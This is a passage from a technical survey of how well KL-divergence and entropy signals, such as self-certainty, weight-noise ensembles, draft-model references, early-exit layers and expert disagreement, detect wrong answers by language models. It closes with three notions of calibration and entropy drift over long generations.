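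Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, found even less benefit in newer reasoning models. They used a version of self-certainty that averages surprisal over only the most likely tokens. Weighting 512 votes by each response's mean score changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-8B and Qwen3-32B by between −0.1 and +0.4 points on five benchmarks. Keeping only the tenth of responses that scored highest over their last 2,048 tokens sometimes helped much more. On one set of competition problems, it raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6 to 83.9 per cent but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9 to 88.9 per cent.

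Self-certainty is more clearly useful when voting is impossible, such as when every response is a different program. On LiveCodeBench, a code-writing benchmark, Kang and colleagues found that choosing responses by self-certainty beat greedy decoding with both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

### Self-certainty against entropy, and the question of length

In later work too, self-certainty mostly separates right from wrong responses better than entropy does. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, compared the two on the same responses from five reasoning models to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They computed both measures from the 20 most likely tokens, and compared right responses only with wrong responses to the same question. The average AUROC was 0.615 for self-certainty and 0.532 for entropy.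 The gap was large for Qwen3-8B (0.672 against 0.499) but tiny for GPT-OSS-20B (0.529 against 0.510), and entropy did slightly better on the smaller of two Gemma 4 models.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) also ranks self-certainty first among four confidence measures; its correlation with accuracy averages 0.605. That correlation is for groups of responses binned by score, so it overstates how well self-certainty predicts whether a single response is right. *IRIS* (2025) tested both orders by training an image generator with a reward for being close to the uniform distribution, and KL(u‖p) worked better than KL(p‖u).

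Kang and colleagues attribute the advantage to self-certainty being less sensitive to length. In their LiveBench-Math responses, self-certainty hardly varied with length, while every other measure gave higher confidence to longer responses. Perplexity also favoured responses that never reached an answer, which often repeated themselves. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) repeats the claim about length as a reason for using self-certainty as a training reward.

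That claim does not hold for every model and task. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to generate 16 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems, and scored them with the 20-token version. Among correct responses to MATH500 problems, the mean score was almost unrelated to length (a rank correlation of −0.08), much as Kang and colleagues would predict. On GSM8K the correlation was −0.50, so longer responses scored as less certain. Preferring the shortest response gave an AUROC of 0.636 there, against 0.595 for the mean score. Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score did no better than chance on either benchmark. If larger reasoning models behave the same way, part of self-certainty's lead over entropy may come from a preference for short responses.

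The content of a response also affects its score. Zhou and colleagues found an average self-certainty of 19.5 on tokens containing digits and 11.7 on ordinary words. A response full of calculations can therefore score higher than one with its reasoning in prose, even if the calculations are wrong.

### Choosing reasoning steps

Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, apply self-certainty before a response is complete. For each reasoning step, which usually ends at a blank line, the model writes two, four or eight candidate continuations, and the program keeps the one with the highest average self-certainty. This continues for up to 40 steps. They tested five Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on MATH500 and on 100 GSM8K problems in English and Danish. The method generally beat greedy decoding, and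 in many comparisons it matched or beat majority voting over the same number of samples. For one Qwen model, accuracy in Danish was up to four times that of greedy decoding.

Most of the gain came from selection in the first few steps. On 100 MATH500 problems with 16 candidates per step, accuracy peaked when the program stopped selecting after those steps and fell when it continued to the end. Legrand and colleagues suggest that repeated selection for confidence eventually favours brittle or degenerate reasoning. Correct responses already had higher self-certainty in their earliest steps, which fits the idea that the choice of approach matters most. The experiments compared self-certainty with greedy decoding and voting but not with entropy, so they do not show that the gain comes specifically from KL(u‖p).

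### Whether the gain comes from unlikely tokens

Most of the evidence suggests that self-certainty's advantage comes from a small number of runners-up, although the formula would place it in the thousands of tokens that entropy ignores. Zhou and colleagues measured the gap between the top logit and the logit of a token further down the ranking. The average AUROC was 0.614 for the gap to the third most likely token, 0.625 for the eleventh, and only 0.001 higher for the hundredth. At lower ranks, the AUROC kept rising slightly for the two Qwen models but fell slightly for GPT-OSS-20B.

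Kang and colleagues replaced the uniform distribution with the frequencies of tokens in the model's own answers to MATH training problems, which gives no weight to tokens that never occurred in those answers. With 64 responses, accuracy on MATH was practically unchanged (56.78 per cent, against 56.46 with the uniform distribution). On GSM8K it fell from 88.55 to 86.35 per cent, perhaps because word problems use different vocabulary from MATH. Each figure comes from a single run.

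The advantage more likely comes from the logarithm. If the top token's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 and a single alternative has the rest, entropy falls by only 0.055 nats, but the gap between the two logits doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. Average entropy therefore depends mostly on the few positions where the prediction is uncertain, while self-certainty also reflects differences among the many positions where one token has nearly all the probability.

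Self-certainty remains useful with truncated sampling if the program computes it before truncation. Kang and colleagues found it useful when sampling with top-p at 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 90 per cent. Computing self-certainty after truncation would make it infinite whenever the sampler excluded a token. Computing it over only the remaining tokens would be no better, because if just one token remained, the distribution would be uniform over one option, and a prediction with no uncertainty would get the lowest possible score, zero. Programs should also compute log-probabilities directly from the logits, because probabilities around 10⁻¹³ round to zero in some 16-bit number formats.

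### Divergence from uniform in attention weights

The same formula can be applied to attention weights. To process a token, a language model uses many attention heads, each of which assigns weights to the positions in the text so far. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much the head draws on each position. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) measures how far these weights are from uniform. For T positions, the divergence is log T − H(P), where P is the set of weights, so for a given T it rises as the entropy of the weights falls. It measures how narrowly a head concentrates on earlier text, and a head can focus on a single word even when the next-token distribution is almost flat.

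The maximum KL divergence from a uniform distribution is log T, which grows with the length of the text. An attention head that puts all its weight on one position scores 4.6 nats after 100 tokens and 6.9 after 1,000. But length does not seem to explain the results, since van Dijk found that the length of the prompt or the response predicted correctness little better than chance.

For each attention head, van Dijk averaged the divergence over the answer's tokens, then trained a logistic regression on answers marked right or wrong. With three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was about 0.84 on trivia questions, 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA and 0.77 to 0.95 on GSM8K. On questions that require combining several facts, it was 0.78 with Mistral-7B, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.62 for a measure based on the highest token entropy. The figures for the two entropy methods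 come from another paper, and neither method learns from marked answers, which gives attention divergence an advantage in the comparison. A classifier trained on the network's internal activations did slightly better than attention divergence on trivia (0.850 against 0.835).

It is still unclear what the divergence means. Van Dijk suggests that a model without the relevant knowledge would spread its attention widely, but also that false answers come from attention fixed on misleading words. Van Dijk also reports that extreme concentration was more common in wrong answers. The regression can handle both patterns because it learns a separate positive or negative weight for each head. The heads it selected differed between datasets and models, and removing the 50 most influential heads raised the AUROC on trivia from 0.858 to 0.872.

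## KL divergence between two predictions as a sign of missing knowledge

Comparing the model's prediction with a better-informed one might distinguish the organist's birth year from the UK city. A better-informed predictor would still spread its probability over several cities but would put nearly all of it on one year, so its prediction would match the model's for the city and differ for the year. A comparison with the uniform distribution can't distinguish the two cases, because the uniform distribution contains no information about either.

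Two identities express this idea mathematically. One compares the model with an ideal predictor, and the other compares several versions of the model with their average. Researchers call the KL term in both "epistemic uncertainty", but the two terms can have completely different values for the same prompt.

### Divergence from an ideal predictor

Suppose p* is the next-token distribution of a perfectly informed predictor and p is the model's. If the next token follows p*, the model's expected log loss is

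log loss = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The first term is aleatoric, because even the ideal predictor would incur it. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* defines epistemic uncertainty as the second term.

| Model's prediction | Ideal prediction | Model's entropy | Log loss | H(p*) | KL(p*‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for each of four cities | The same | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.25 for each of four years | 1 for one of the years | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
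| 0.99 for a wrong year, 0.01 for the right one | 1 for the right year | 0.06 | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |

Entropy and log loss are the same for the city and the organist, but the KL term is zero for the city and 1.39 nats for the organist. Entropy does not detect the confident mistake in the last row, where the KL term is largest.

The order of the two predictions matters. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* mentions an earlier proposal for classifiers that puts the model's prediction first. The model gives some probability to years that the ideal predictor rules out, so in that order the divergence would be infinite for both birth-year predictions and could not distinguish mild ignorance from a confident mistake.

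The KL term also depends on what the ideal predictor p* is meant to predict. If p* describes what people write on the web, and most of them repeat a misconception, a model that gives the true answer diverges from p*. So does a chat model that answers in full sentences where web writers would use one word. The KL term measures missing knowledge only if p* describes good answers to the prompt, and no corpus provides that distribution.

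### Disagreement between versions of a model

The second identity needs no ideal predictor. Training data rarely determine a model completely, since a different random start or a different sample of text would have produced a somewhat different model. Suppose K such versions make predictions p₁ to p_K, with the average p̄. Then

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ) + (1/K) Σₖ KL(pₖ‖p̄)

The entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy plus the average divergence from the average prediction. This is because each KL(pₖ‖p̄) equals the expected surprisal under p̄ of a token drawn from pₖ, minus the entropy of pₖ. The average of that expected surprisal over the versions is the entropy of p̄.

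Here are three pairs of versions choosing between two tokens.

| Predictions of the two versions | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | KL part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99/1 and 1/99 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 99/1 and 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same average and so the same total entropy. In the first pair, both versions give the tokens equal probability, as they might when two adjectives are both good choices. In the second, each version gives nearly all its probability to a different token, which suggests that the training data did not determine which token is right. With two versions, the KL part is their JS divergence. With K versions, it can't exceed log K, which is 1.10 nats for three versions.

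The third pair shows how this measure differs from divergence from an ideal predictor. If both versions give 99 per cent to the same wrong year, their disagreement is zero, but each diverges from the ideal prediction by 4.61 nats. The versions can also disagree even when their average prediction is ideal. If two answers are equally acceptable and each version gives most of its probability to a different one, the KL part is 0.637.

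The two measures agree if one of the versions is the ideal predictor and each version is equally likely to be it. The ideal prediction's expected divergence from the average then equals the KL part. In the second row, that divergence is 0.637 whichever version is right. Disagreement therefore estimates ignorance only as well as the versions represent what might be true.

Nobody has p* or the full range of plausible versions, so every practical method uses a substitute. The common objection is that the divergence then depends on the substitute as well as on the model's knowledge. The divergence can rise because the method adds more noise, because the reference model is weak, or because an early layer was never trained to make predictions. The objection is stronger against some substitutes than others, and the available replies also differ.

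### Adding noise to the weights

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, create the versions by adding random noise to one model's weights. The method needs no training. It changes the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier token. For each matrix W₀, the program finds the directions in which the matrix has the strongest effect, keeps a few of them as U′, and adds Gaussian noise ε along them:

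W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

The original model writes the response. For each token, the program draws new noise, runs several noisy copies of the model on the text so far and averages their predictions. It then computes the total entropy, the average entropy and the KL part from the second identity, and adds up each quantity over the response. Zhang and colleagues show that such a sum, averaged over many sampled responses, equals the uncertainty over all possible responses to the prompt. The sum for a single response can be far from that average.

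They tested how well each sum separates right from wrong responses to math problems. The table gives AUROCs for two Llama models. It also includes the summed surprisal of the same responses, which requires no noisy copies. DeepScaleR is a collection of difficult problems from several sources.

| Model and benchmark | KL part | Average entropy | Total entropy | Surprisal, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
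| 8B, MATH500 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.814 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 0.783 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.800 |
| 8B, DeepScaleR | 0.849 | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.846 |
| 1B, MATH500 | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.794 |
| 1B, GSM8K | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.737 |
| 1B, DeepScaleR | 0.829 | 0.835 | 0.836 | 0.826 |

The KL part beat total entropy in only one of the six comparisons, by less than half a point, and trailed it on all three benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ordinary surprisal did nearly as well as the KL part, and better on GSM8K. These results don't support the idea that isolating the KL part removes harmless uncertainty and leaves a cleaner signal of error. However, such a benefit is hard to show in mathematics, because most problems have only one right answer.

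Much of the performance comes from length, because a sum over tokens grows with the response and wrong responses tend to be longer. With the smaller Llama model, length alone had an AUROC of 0.763 on MATH500 and 0.787 on DeepScaleR. When Zhang and colleagues divided by length, the KL part's AUROC fell to 0.616 on MATH500 and 0.621 on DeepScaleR, but total entropy's fell further, to 0.571 and 0.562. This is better evidence that the KL part carries information of its own. However, total entropy remained ahead on GSM8K (0.709 against 0.660), and average self-certainty beat both on all three benchmarks, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.74.

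The KL part also did slightly better at choosing among responses to the same question. Zhang and colleagues took 256 responses from the 8B model for each MATH500 problem, kept the best-scoring tenth and took a majority vote. Accuracy was 65.3 per cent with the KL part, 63.9 with total entropy and 64.1 with surprisal. On GSM8K, the three accuracies were within 0.2 points of one another.

FactScore tests factual knowledge directly by breaking generated text into individual facts and checking each one. With a small Qwen model, the precision of all responses was 52.4 per cent. The half with the lowest average entropy had a precision of 61.5 per cent, but the half with the lowest KL part had only 45.3 per cent. Selecting responses by KL, the supposed measure of missing knowledge, therefore gave lower precision than not selecting at all. This result comes from a single model and dataset, but the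 test is the closest of these to the organist question.

The amount of noise is an arbitrary choice. Zhang and colleagues set its standard deviation to 0.1. They found that much smaller values gave no useful gain over surprisal, while above about 0.2 the uncertainty estimates rose sharply because the noise was damaging the model. For small amounts of noise, a short calculation shows what the KL part measures. With two possible tokens, it is approximately

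KL part ≈ ½ p(1 − p) s²

where p is the probability of the first token and s is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between the two logits. Doubling the noise quadruples the KL part, so the number has no meaning without the noise setting.

Multiplying every score by four leaves the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the ranking. But p(1 − p) is 25 times as large for an even split as for 99/1, so noise that affects every pair of logits equally will produce more disagreement wherever the prediction is already spread out, whatever the cause of the spread. This would explain why the KL part and entropy performed so similarly. The KL part adds information only to the extent that noise moves the logits more on prompts where the model lacks knowledge.

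Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that average entropy and the KL part differ. Raising the sampling temperature increased average entropy considerably but changed the KL part little. In individual examples, both rose around specific mistakes, such as where the model reversed the numbers in a problem that required subtracting 7,200 from 9,600. But a small, random change in weights is very different from retraining on other text. If every copy inherits the same false date from the original model, the copies will usually agree on it.

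### Small models in place of noisy copies

Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use small draft models as the versions. Some systems already run a draft model to speed up generation, letting it propose several tokens that a large model then accepts or rejects. The researchers' method measures how far the drafts' predictions, q₁ to q_K, lie from p̄, the average prediction of the large model's plausible versions. This divides into two parts:

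(1/K) Σₖ KL(qₖ‖p̄) = JS(q₁, …, q_K) + KL(q̄‖p̄)

The first part is the disagreement among the drafts, and the second is the gap between the drafts' average, q̄, and the large model's average, p̄. To avoid running many noisy copies of the large model, Park and colleagues train a separate model to predict p̄. At each training step, they add new noise to the large model and train the separate model to match the noisy prediction. This works because the prediction q with the smallest average KL(pₖ‖q) is the average of the pₖ.

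The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B as the large model and 3B Llama models as drafts. The large model wrote four responses to each GSM8K question, and each of six drafts was trained on a separate part of these responses. The drafts were grouped in pairs, with each pair serving as a proxy for one noisy copy of the large model. Separate training data mattered because drafts that differed only in their random starting noise became so similar after training that their disagreement almost vanished.

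Trained drafts estimated the large model's epistemic uncertainty with 38 per cent less error than untrained ones, and the correlation between the estimated and reference rankings rose from 0.88 to 0.92. But the reference values came from three noisy copies of the 8B model, so the experiment tested how well drafts imitate the effects of added noise and could not test whether those effects correspond to gaps in the model's knowledge.

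The better estimates did not help detect wrong answers. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.785 with untrained drafts, 0.784 with trained drafts and 0.782 with noisy copies of the 8B model. When the researchers converted the scores into probabilities of error, however, training the drafts improved calibration, reducing the average gap between predicted and observed error rates from 0.076 to 0.058.

One table in the paper puts the compute for the 3B drafts at 0.75 times that of three passes of the 8B model, and another puts it at 1.08 times. The 0.75 figure matches the six drafts alone, which have 18 billion parameters in total, compared with 24 billion for three 8B passes. The 1.08 figure adds a pass of the 8B model. With 1B drafts, the total compute falls to 0.58 times that of the three 8B passes, with an AUROC of 0.778.

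An identity in the same paper makes the objection about weak references precise. For any reference prediction q,

(1/K) Σₖ KL(pₖ‖q) = (1/K) Σₖ KL(pₖ‖p̄) + KL(p̄‖q)

The left side is the measured divergence. On the right, the first term is the disagreement among the large model's versions, and the last term is the mismatch between the large model and the reference. The mismatch is never negative, so a poor reference always makes the large model appear to be missing more knowledge than the disagreement among its versions implies.

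Suppose the large model gives 0.97 to the organist's correct birth year and 0.01 to each of three others, while every draft gives 0.25 to each. The drafts' disagreement is zero, but KL(q̄‖p̄) is 2.08 nats, which wrongly suggests that the large model lacks the knowledge, when only the drafts do.

Park and colleagues reply that small models preserve the ranking even when their estimates are wrong. Replacing 3B drafts with 1B drafts raised the estimation error from 0.204 to 0.444 but lowered the correlation with the reference ranking only from 0.917 to 0.895. The reply is reasonable for GSM8K, where both sizes of model have learned the relevant arithmetic, but less convincing for rare facts, which a large model is more likely to have memorized.

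### A larger model as the reference

Using a larger model as the reference reverses this problem, because it is more likely to have the missing knowledge. The first identity offers some support for this approach. If a larger model's log loss on a text is 0.3 nats lower than a smaller model's, then the smaller model's average divergence from p* must be at least 0.3 nats, because the entropy of p* is the same for both and the larger model's own divergence can't be negative. This bound applies only to averages over text that follows p*, and may not hold for a single token or for text that the smaller model wrote.

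Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to individual tokens in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, using a much larger model in place of the truth. They treated a small model's uncertainty as epistemic if the larger model was confident, and as aleatoric if both were uncertain. They trained simple classifiers to predict the larger model's confidence from the small model's internal activations. The classifiers worked well, including on kinds of text that were not in their training data.

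This study compared confidence rather than measuring KL divergence, but its result is relevant to both. It suggests that a small model's activations contain some information about whether its uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Once trained, the classifier needs only the small model, so it is useful even when the larger model is not available to answer the question directly.

The larger model is an imperfect reference. If the organist's birth year was in neither model's training data, both will be uncertain, and the method will class the question with the UK city. If both have learned the same false date, the divergence between them will be close to zero. Differences in post-training can instead create a large divergence over wording. Computing KL also requires the two models to share a vocabulary, which generally limits the choice to models from the same family.

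### The same model with and without a source document

The better-informed reference can also be the same model with a relevant document in its prompt. The program runs the model twice on the same partial answer, with and without the document, and computes KL(with‖without).

Suppose the model, without a document, assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of four birth years for the organist. With the parish register in the prompt, it assigns 0.97 to the correct year and 0.01 to each of the others. The divergence is 1.22 nats, and in this case it measures information the model lacked.

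The KL divergence between a model's predictions with and without a document measures how much the document changed the prediction. To interpret it as a sign of missing knowledge, we need to know that the document is correct and that the question has only one answer. Suppose the model is asked to name a UK city and gives four cities a probability of 0.25 each. Adding a document about Leeds could raise Leeds to 0.97 and lower the others to 0.01 each, a divergence of 1.22 nats, although all four cities were already correct answers. A document with a false birth year could change the prediction of that year just as much. If the model ignored a document containing an answer it didn't know, the divergence would be zero despite its ignorance.

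*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* develops a more general version. Its ideal predictor is the same model with the best possible prompt, which might include instructions as well as information. Finding that prompt would require searching through an impossible number of token sequences. The paper therefore works with an upper limit on the divergence:

KL(ideal‖actual) ≤ 2‖W‖ · ‖h* − h‖

Here h is the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers that the matrix W turns into logits, and h* is the final hidden state when the model is given the ideal prompt. W is fixed, so the limit depends only on the distance between h and h*.

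Because h* is unknown, the paper proposes three differences that may matter for questions about a supplied document: whether the model relies on the document, understands it, and answers honestly. For each, the program runs the model on the same answer under two contrasting conditions and finds the main direction in which the hidden states differ. For reliance, it instructs the model either to look at the context or to use its own knowledge. For understanding, it supplies the document with or without the correct answer appended. For honesty, it instructs the model to be honest or to lie. The program then uses 256 labelled examples to select the most useful layers and learn how to weight the three features.

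The method was tested on questions about scientific papers (Qasper), Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA) and stories (NarrativeQA). With Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.753 on Qasper (against 0.747 for the best rival method), 0.780 on HotpotQA (against 0.734) and 0.740 on NarrativeQA (against 0.752). With Mistral-7B it did poorly on the stories, with an AUROC of 0.651 against the best rival's 0.763. The paper attributes this to stories that exceeded Mistral's context limit, but only 13 per cent of them were that long, and several rival methods did much better on the same set.

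These results support using the three features to detect errors, but they don't confirm that the features measure KL divergence. A small distance between hidden states guarantees a small divergence, but the divergence can also be small when the distance is large. For example, a change to the hidden state that raises every logit equally leaves the prediction unchanged. The method also assumes that each feature in the ideal model is a fixed multiple of the same feature in the actual model. This removes h* from the calculation and leaves a weighted sum of three observed features, with weights fitted to correct and incorrect answers.

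### Early and final layers

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. A program can apply the output matrix to an intermediate layer's output as if that layer were the last, which is known as early exit. It can then compare the resulting prediction with the final one. Both predictions come from the same forward pass.

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used this comparison in *DoLa*, a decoding method meant to make answers more factual. They observed that predictions of easy words often settle in the middle layers, while predictions of names and dates keep changing in later layers. DoLa selects the early layer with the highest JS divergence from the final layer and favours tokens whose probability rises from that layer to the final one. A high divergence here suggests that later layers are adding factual knowledge, which is almost the opposite of knowledge being missing.

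Early-exit predictions may also mean little, because the output matrix is normally trained to decode only the last layer. *PruneCD* (2025), a later decoding method, reports a mean entropy of 11.75 for early exits and 1.37 for the full model. A uniform distribution over 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's vocabulary, has an entropy of 11.76 nats. If the early prediction is practically uniform, KL(final‖early) is highest when the model is most confident, and it gives no information beyond the final prediction's entropy.

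One response is to build a better shallow model. *PruneCD* removes some layers but still runs those near the output, which produces more informative predictions than stopping early. *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) avoids the problem of an untrained output by comparing the full model with a shallow extra head trained to predict tokens. In its experiments on mathematics, divergence was higher for harder problems, and lower divergence accompanied more accurate reasoning.

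*Multiple Token Divergence* interprets its measure as computational effort, meaning how much the full model changes the shallow prediction. Effort and missing knowledge often coincide on difficult problems, but either can occur without the other. A model may need all its layers to work out a correct answer, which gives a high divergence. It may also give a wrong answer with low divergence because a common misconception already dominates the shallow prediction.

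### Disagreement among experts

Mixture-of-experts models seem to already contain a set of versions to compare. In each layer, a small network called a router assigns weights to many subnetworks, called experts, and only the few with the highest weights run. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, tested whether disagreement among the selected experts reveals false statements. They used OLMoE, which runs 8 of its 64 experts per token in each layer, and a Gemma 4 model, which selects 8 of 128 and also has a shared expert.

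Experts produce vectors rather than next-token distributions, so the researchers could not compute KL between them directly. They used cosine similarity instead, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The score is the average similarity across all pairs of selected experts, weighted by the router. Low similarity should indicate disagreement, as with the versions in the second identity.

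Expert similarity performed poorly as a detector by itself. The table gives average AUROC over five sets of questions, for whole answers and for individual tokens. Router entropy measures how evenly the router spreads its weights over the experts.

| Signal | OLMoE, answers | OLMoE, tokens | Gemma 4, answers | Gemma 4, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.442 | 0.717 | 0.437 |
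| Token entropy | 0.381 | 0.639 | 0.604 | 0.541 |
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.574 | 0.327 | 0.446 |
| Classifier using all internal signals | 0.882 | 0.736 | 0.912 | 0.753 |

Expert similarity was useful only for whole answers from Gemma 4. This is less surprising given that experts are trained together and the model adds their outputs. Two experts' outputs can point in different directions because they contribute different parts of one answer, whereas each version in the second identity can produce a complete prediction of the same token.

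The formula also mixes disagreement between experts with the router's weights, because it includes each expert's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Suppose eight experts have completely unrelated outputs. If the router gives each a weight of 0.125, the score is 0.125. If it gives one expert 0.65 and the others 0.05 each, the score rises to 0.44, although the outputs are no more similar than before.

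Fonseca and colleagues combine several signals because single signals are weak. Their method, InnerExpert, trains a classifier on measures of routing, expert outputs, hidden states and attention. Another language model labelled the training answers by comparing them with reference evidence. The training questions came from news quizzes in 2024 and 2025, and one test set contained questions from January to June 2026 about events after the models' training. On that test set, the version in the table had token-level AUROCs of 0.810 for OLMoE and 0.805 for Gemma 4. Collecting the signals and running the classifier took about three times as long as ordinary generation.

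Training on labelled answers means that nobody has to choose a scale for each signal or decide in advance whether a high value is good or bad. It also weakens the link with the second identity, because the classifier can use any pattern that accompanies errors in its training data. Fonseca and colleagues note that internal signals can still miss false statements that the language model repeats from its training text, a problem that their test on recent events mostly avoids.

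## Whether token probabilities are calibrated

Entropy, self-certainty and most KL signals depend on a model's probabilities, so it matters whether those probabilities are calibrated. Researchers use "calibration" for at least three properties of language models, and a model can have one without the others.

### Three kinds of calibration

A model has next-token calibration if, on text it did not write, the tokens it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out to be the next token 70 per cent of the time. If the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, a calibrated model's probability for that token also matches how often the answer is right.

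Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy-calibrated if the average entropy of the text it generates equals its average log loss on human text. A model with too much entropy tends to write incoherently, and one with too little tends to repeat itself.

Semantic calibration concerns the meaning of whole answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample many answers to each question and group those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They take the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. If the model is semantically calibrated, the most common answer is right for 70 per cent of the questions on which the model's confidence is 0.7.

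A model can be next-token calibrated without being entropy calibrated. For example, a language might have two words, "tick" and "tock", that always alternate. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 in every context that occurs in this language is next-token calibrated, with a log loss of 0.69 nats. But when it generates text, it repeats the previous word half the time. Real text never contains such repeats, so next-token calibration doesn't constrain what the model predicts after one. If it then spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, the entropy jumps to 11.5 nats.

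Entropy calibration can hold without next-token calibration. If a model's own text has too much entropy, an engineer can lower the temperature until the text's average entropy matches the model's average log loss on human text. But if the next-token probabilities agreed with observed frequencies before, lowering the temperature makes them too extreme.

Semantic calibration doesn't require either of the other two kinds. If a chatbot began every answer with "Certainly!", which human writers rarely do, its first-token probabilities would be far from the frequencies in human text, but the share of its samples that name the right capital could still match its accuracy. A model can also be calibrated on tokens in general but overconfident about birth years, because the few tokens that state a year hardly affect an average over all text.

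A model can have all three properties and still predict poorly. One example is a model that ignores the context and always gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of all words, the model gives it 0.05 everywhere, so its next-token calibration is perfect. Its entropy and its log loss are both −Σ f log f, where f is the frequency of each word, so it has entropy calibration too. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) mentions such a model as a trivial way to keep entropy stable.

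If a model of this kind answers a set of yes/no questions, 70 per cent of which have the answer "yes", and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 every time, it is right 70 per cent of the time and so is also semantically calibrated. A perfectly informed predictor would put all its probability on the right answer. The KL divergence from that predictor to the model is 0.36 nats when the answer is "yes" and 1.20 when it is "no", or 0.61 on average, which is the model's entire log loss. Calibration therefore does not guarantee a small divergence from the truth. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point about a model that is always 70 per cent confident and right 70 per cent of the time, so that nobody can tell from its confidence which answers are wrong.

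### Why training on log loss produces calibration

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions where the answer is "yes" only 60 per cent of the time. Its log loss is 0.696 nats. Changing the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673, and training on log loss favours any change that reduces the loss. The model can make this correction without learning the answer to any of the questions. It only has to recognize when it is overconfident, which is why calibration can be much easier to learn than accuracy.

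Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated for a given grouping of answers exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind would reduce its log loss. These adjustments multiply the probability of every answer in the largest group by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The theorem covers any grouping, whether by meaning, first letter or length.

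A similar argument shows that average entropy must equal log loss if no small change from a temperature of 1 would reduce the log loss. At that temperature, the derivative of log loss with respect to inverse temperature is the log loss minus the average entropy, so it is zero only when the two are equal. This fits the close match between average surprisal and average entropy in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, where the model was always predicting the next token of human text. The argument doesn't apply when the model continues its own text, including its own mistakes.

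### Entropy drift along a generation

Braverman and colleagues found that entropy rises as models continue their own text. GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a perplexity of 23.7 on test text, but the text it generated had the entropy of a uniform choice among 61.2 words, an increase from 3.17 to 4.11 nats. Three other models of the time also had too much entropy, and the smallest increase was from 28.1 to 34.7 effective words.

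Even very accurate next-token prediction does not rule this out. As Cao and colleagues summarize an earlier result by Braverman and colleagues, if a model has a KL divergence of ε from the true distribution, its entropy at step t can differ from its log loss by as much as

ε + √(εt)

If ε is 0.01 nats, the difference can be up to 0.11 nats at the first token, 1.01 at the hundredth and 3.17 at the thousandth. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which converts the divergence for the whole text into a limit on how far an average can move. That divergence grows with the text's length because the divergences at successive tokens add up.

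The original version of the limit is looser because it also includes the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token, it allows a difference of 16.4 nats, which is more than the maximum possible entropy of 11.5 nats. Both versions describe the worst case, so they don't predict how much a real model will drift.

Cao and colleagues measured the drift in 19 base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. Each model continued 128-token excerpts from 5,000 Wikipedia articles, 5,000 Reddit stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems, generating up to 1,024 tokens for each. Log loss on the human-written continuations stayed level or fell slightly with position, but the entropy of the generated continuations kept rising.

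Larger models were hardly better on ordinary text. Excess entropy was roughly proportional to model size to the power −0.05 for articles and stories, and −0.3 for code. A model ten times as large would therefore have about 11 per cent less excess entropy on text and 50 per cent less on code. The newer families improved faster with size, with exponents of around −0.13 for text and −0.35 for code. Cao and colleagues suspect that changes in training data explain this, but most developers don't publish the details.

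To explain the difference between text and code, they propose a simplified model that derails after generating a token it saw only once in training. From then on it writes text with higher entropy, so average entropy rises steadily as more samples derail. In many kinds of text, the frequency of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/i^α. With m training tokens, the chance of generating a token seen only once is then proportional to

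m^(1/α − 1)

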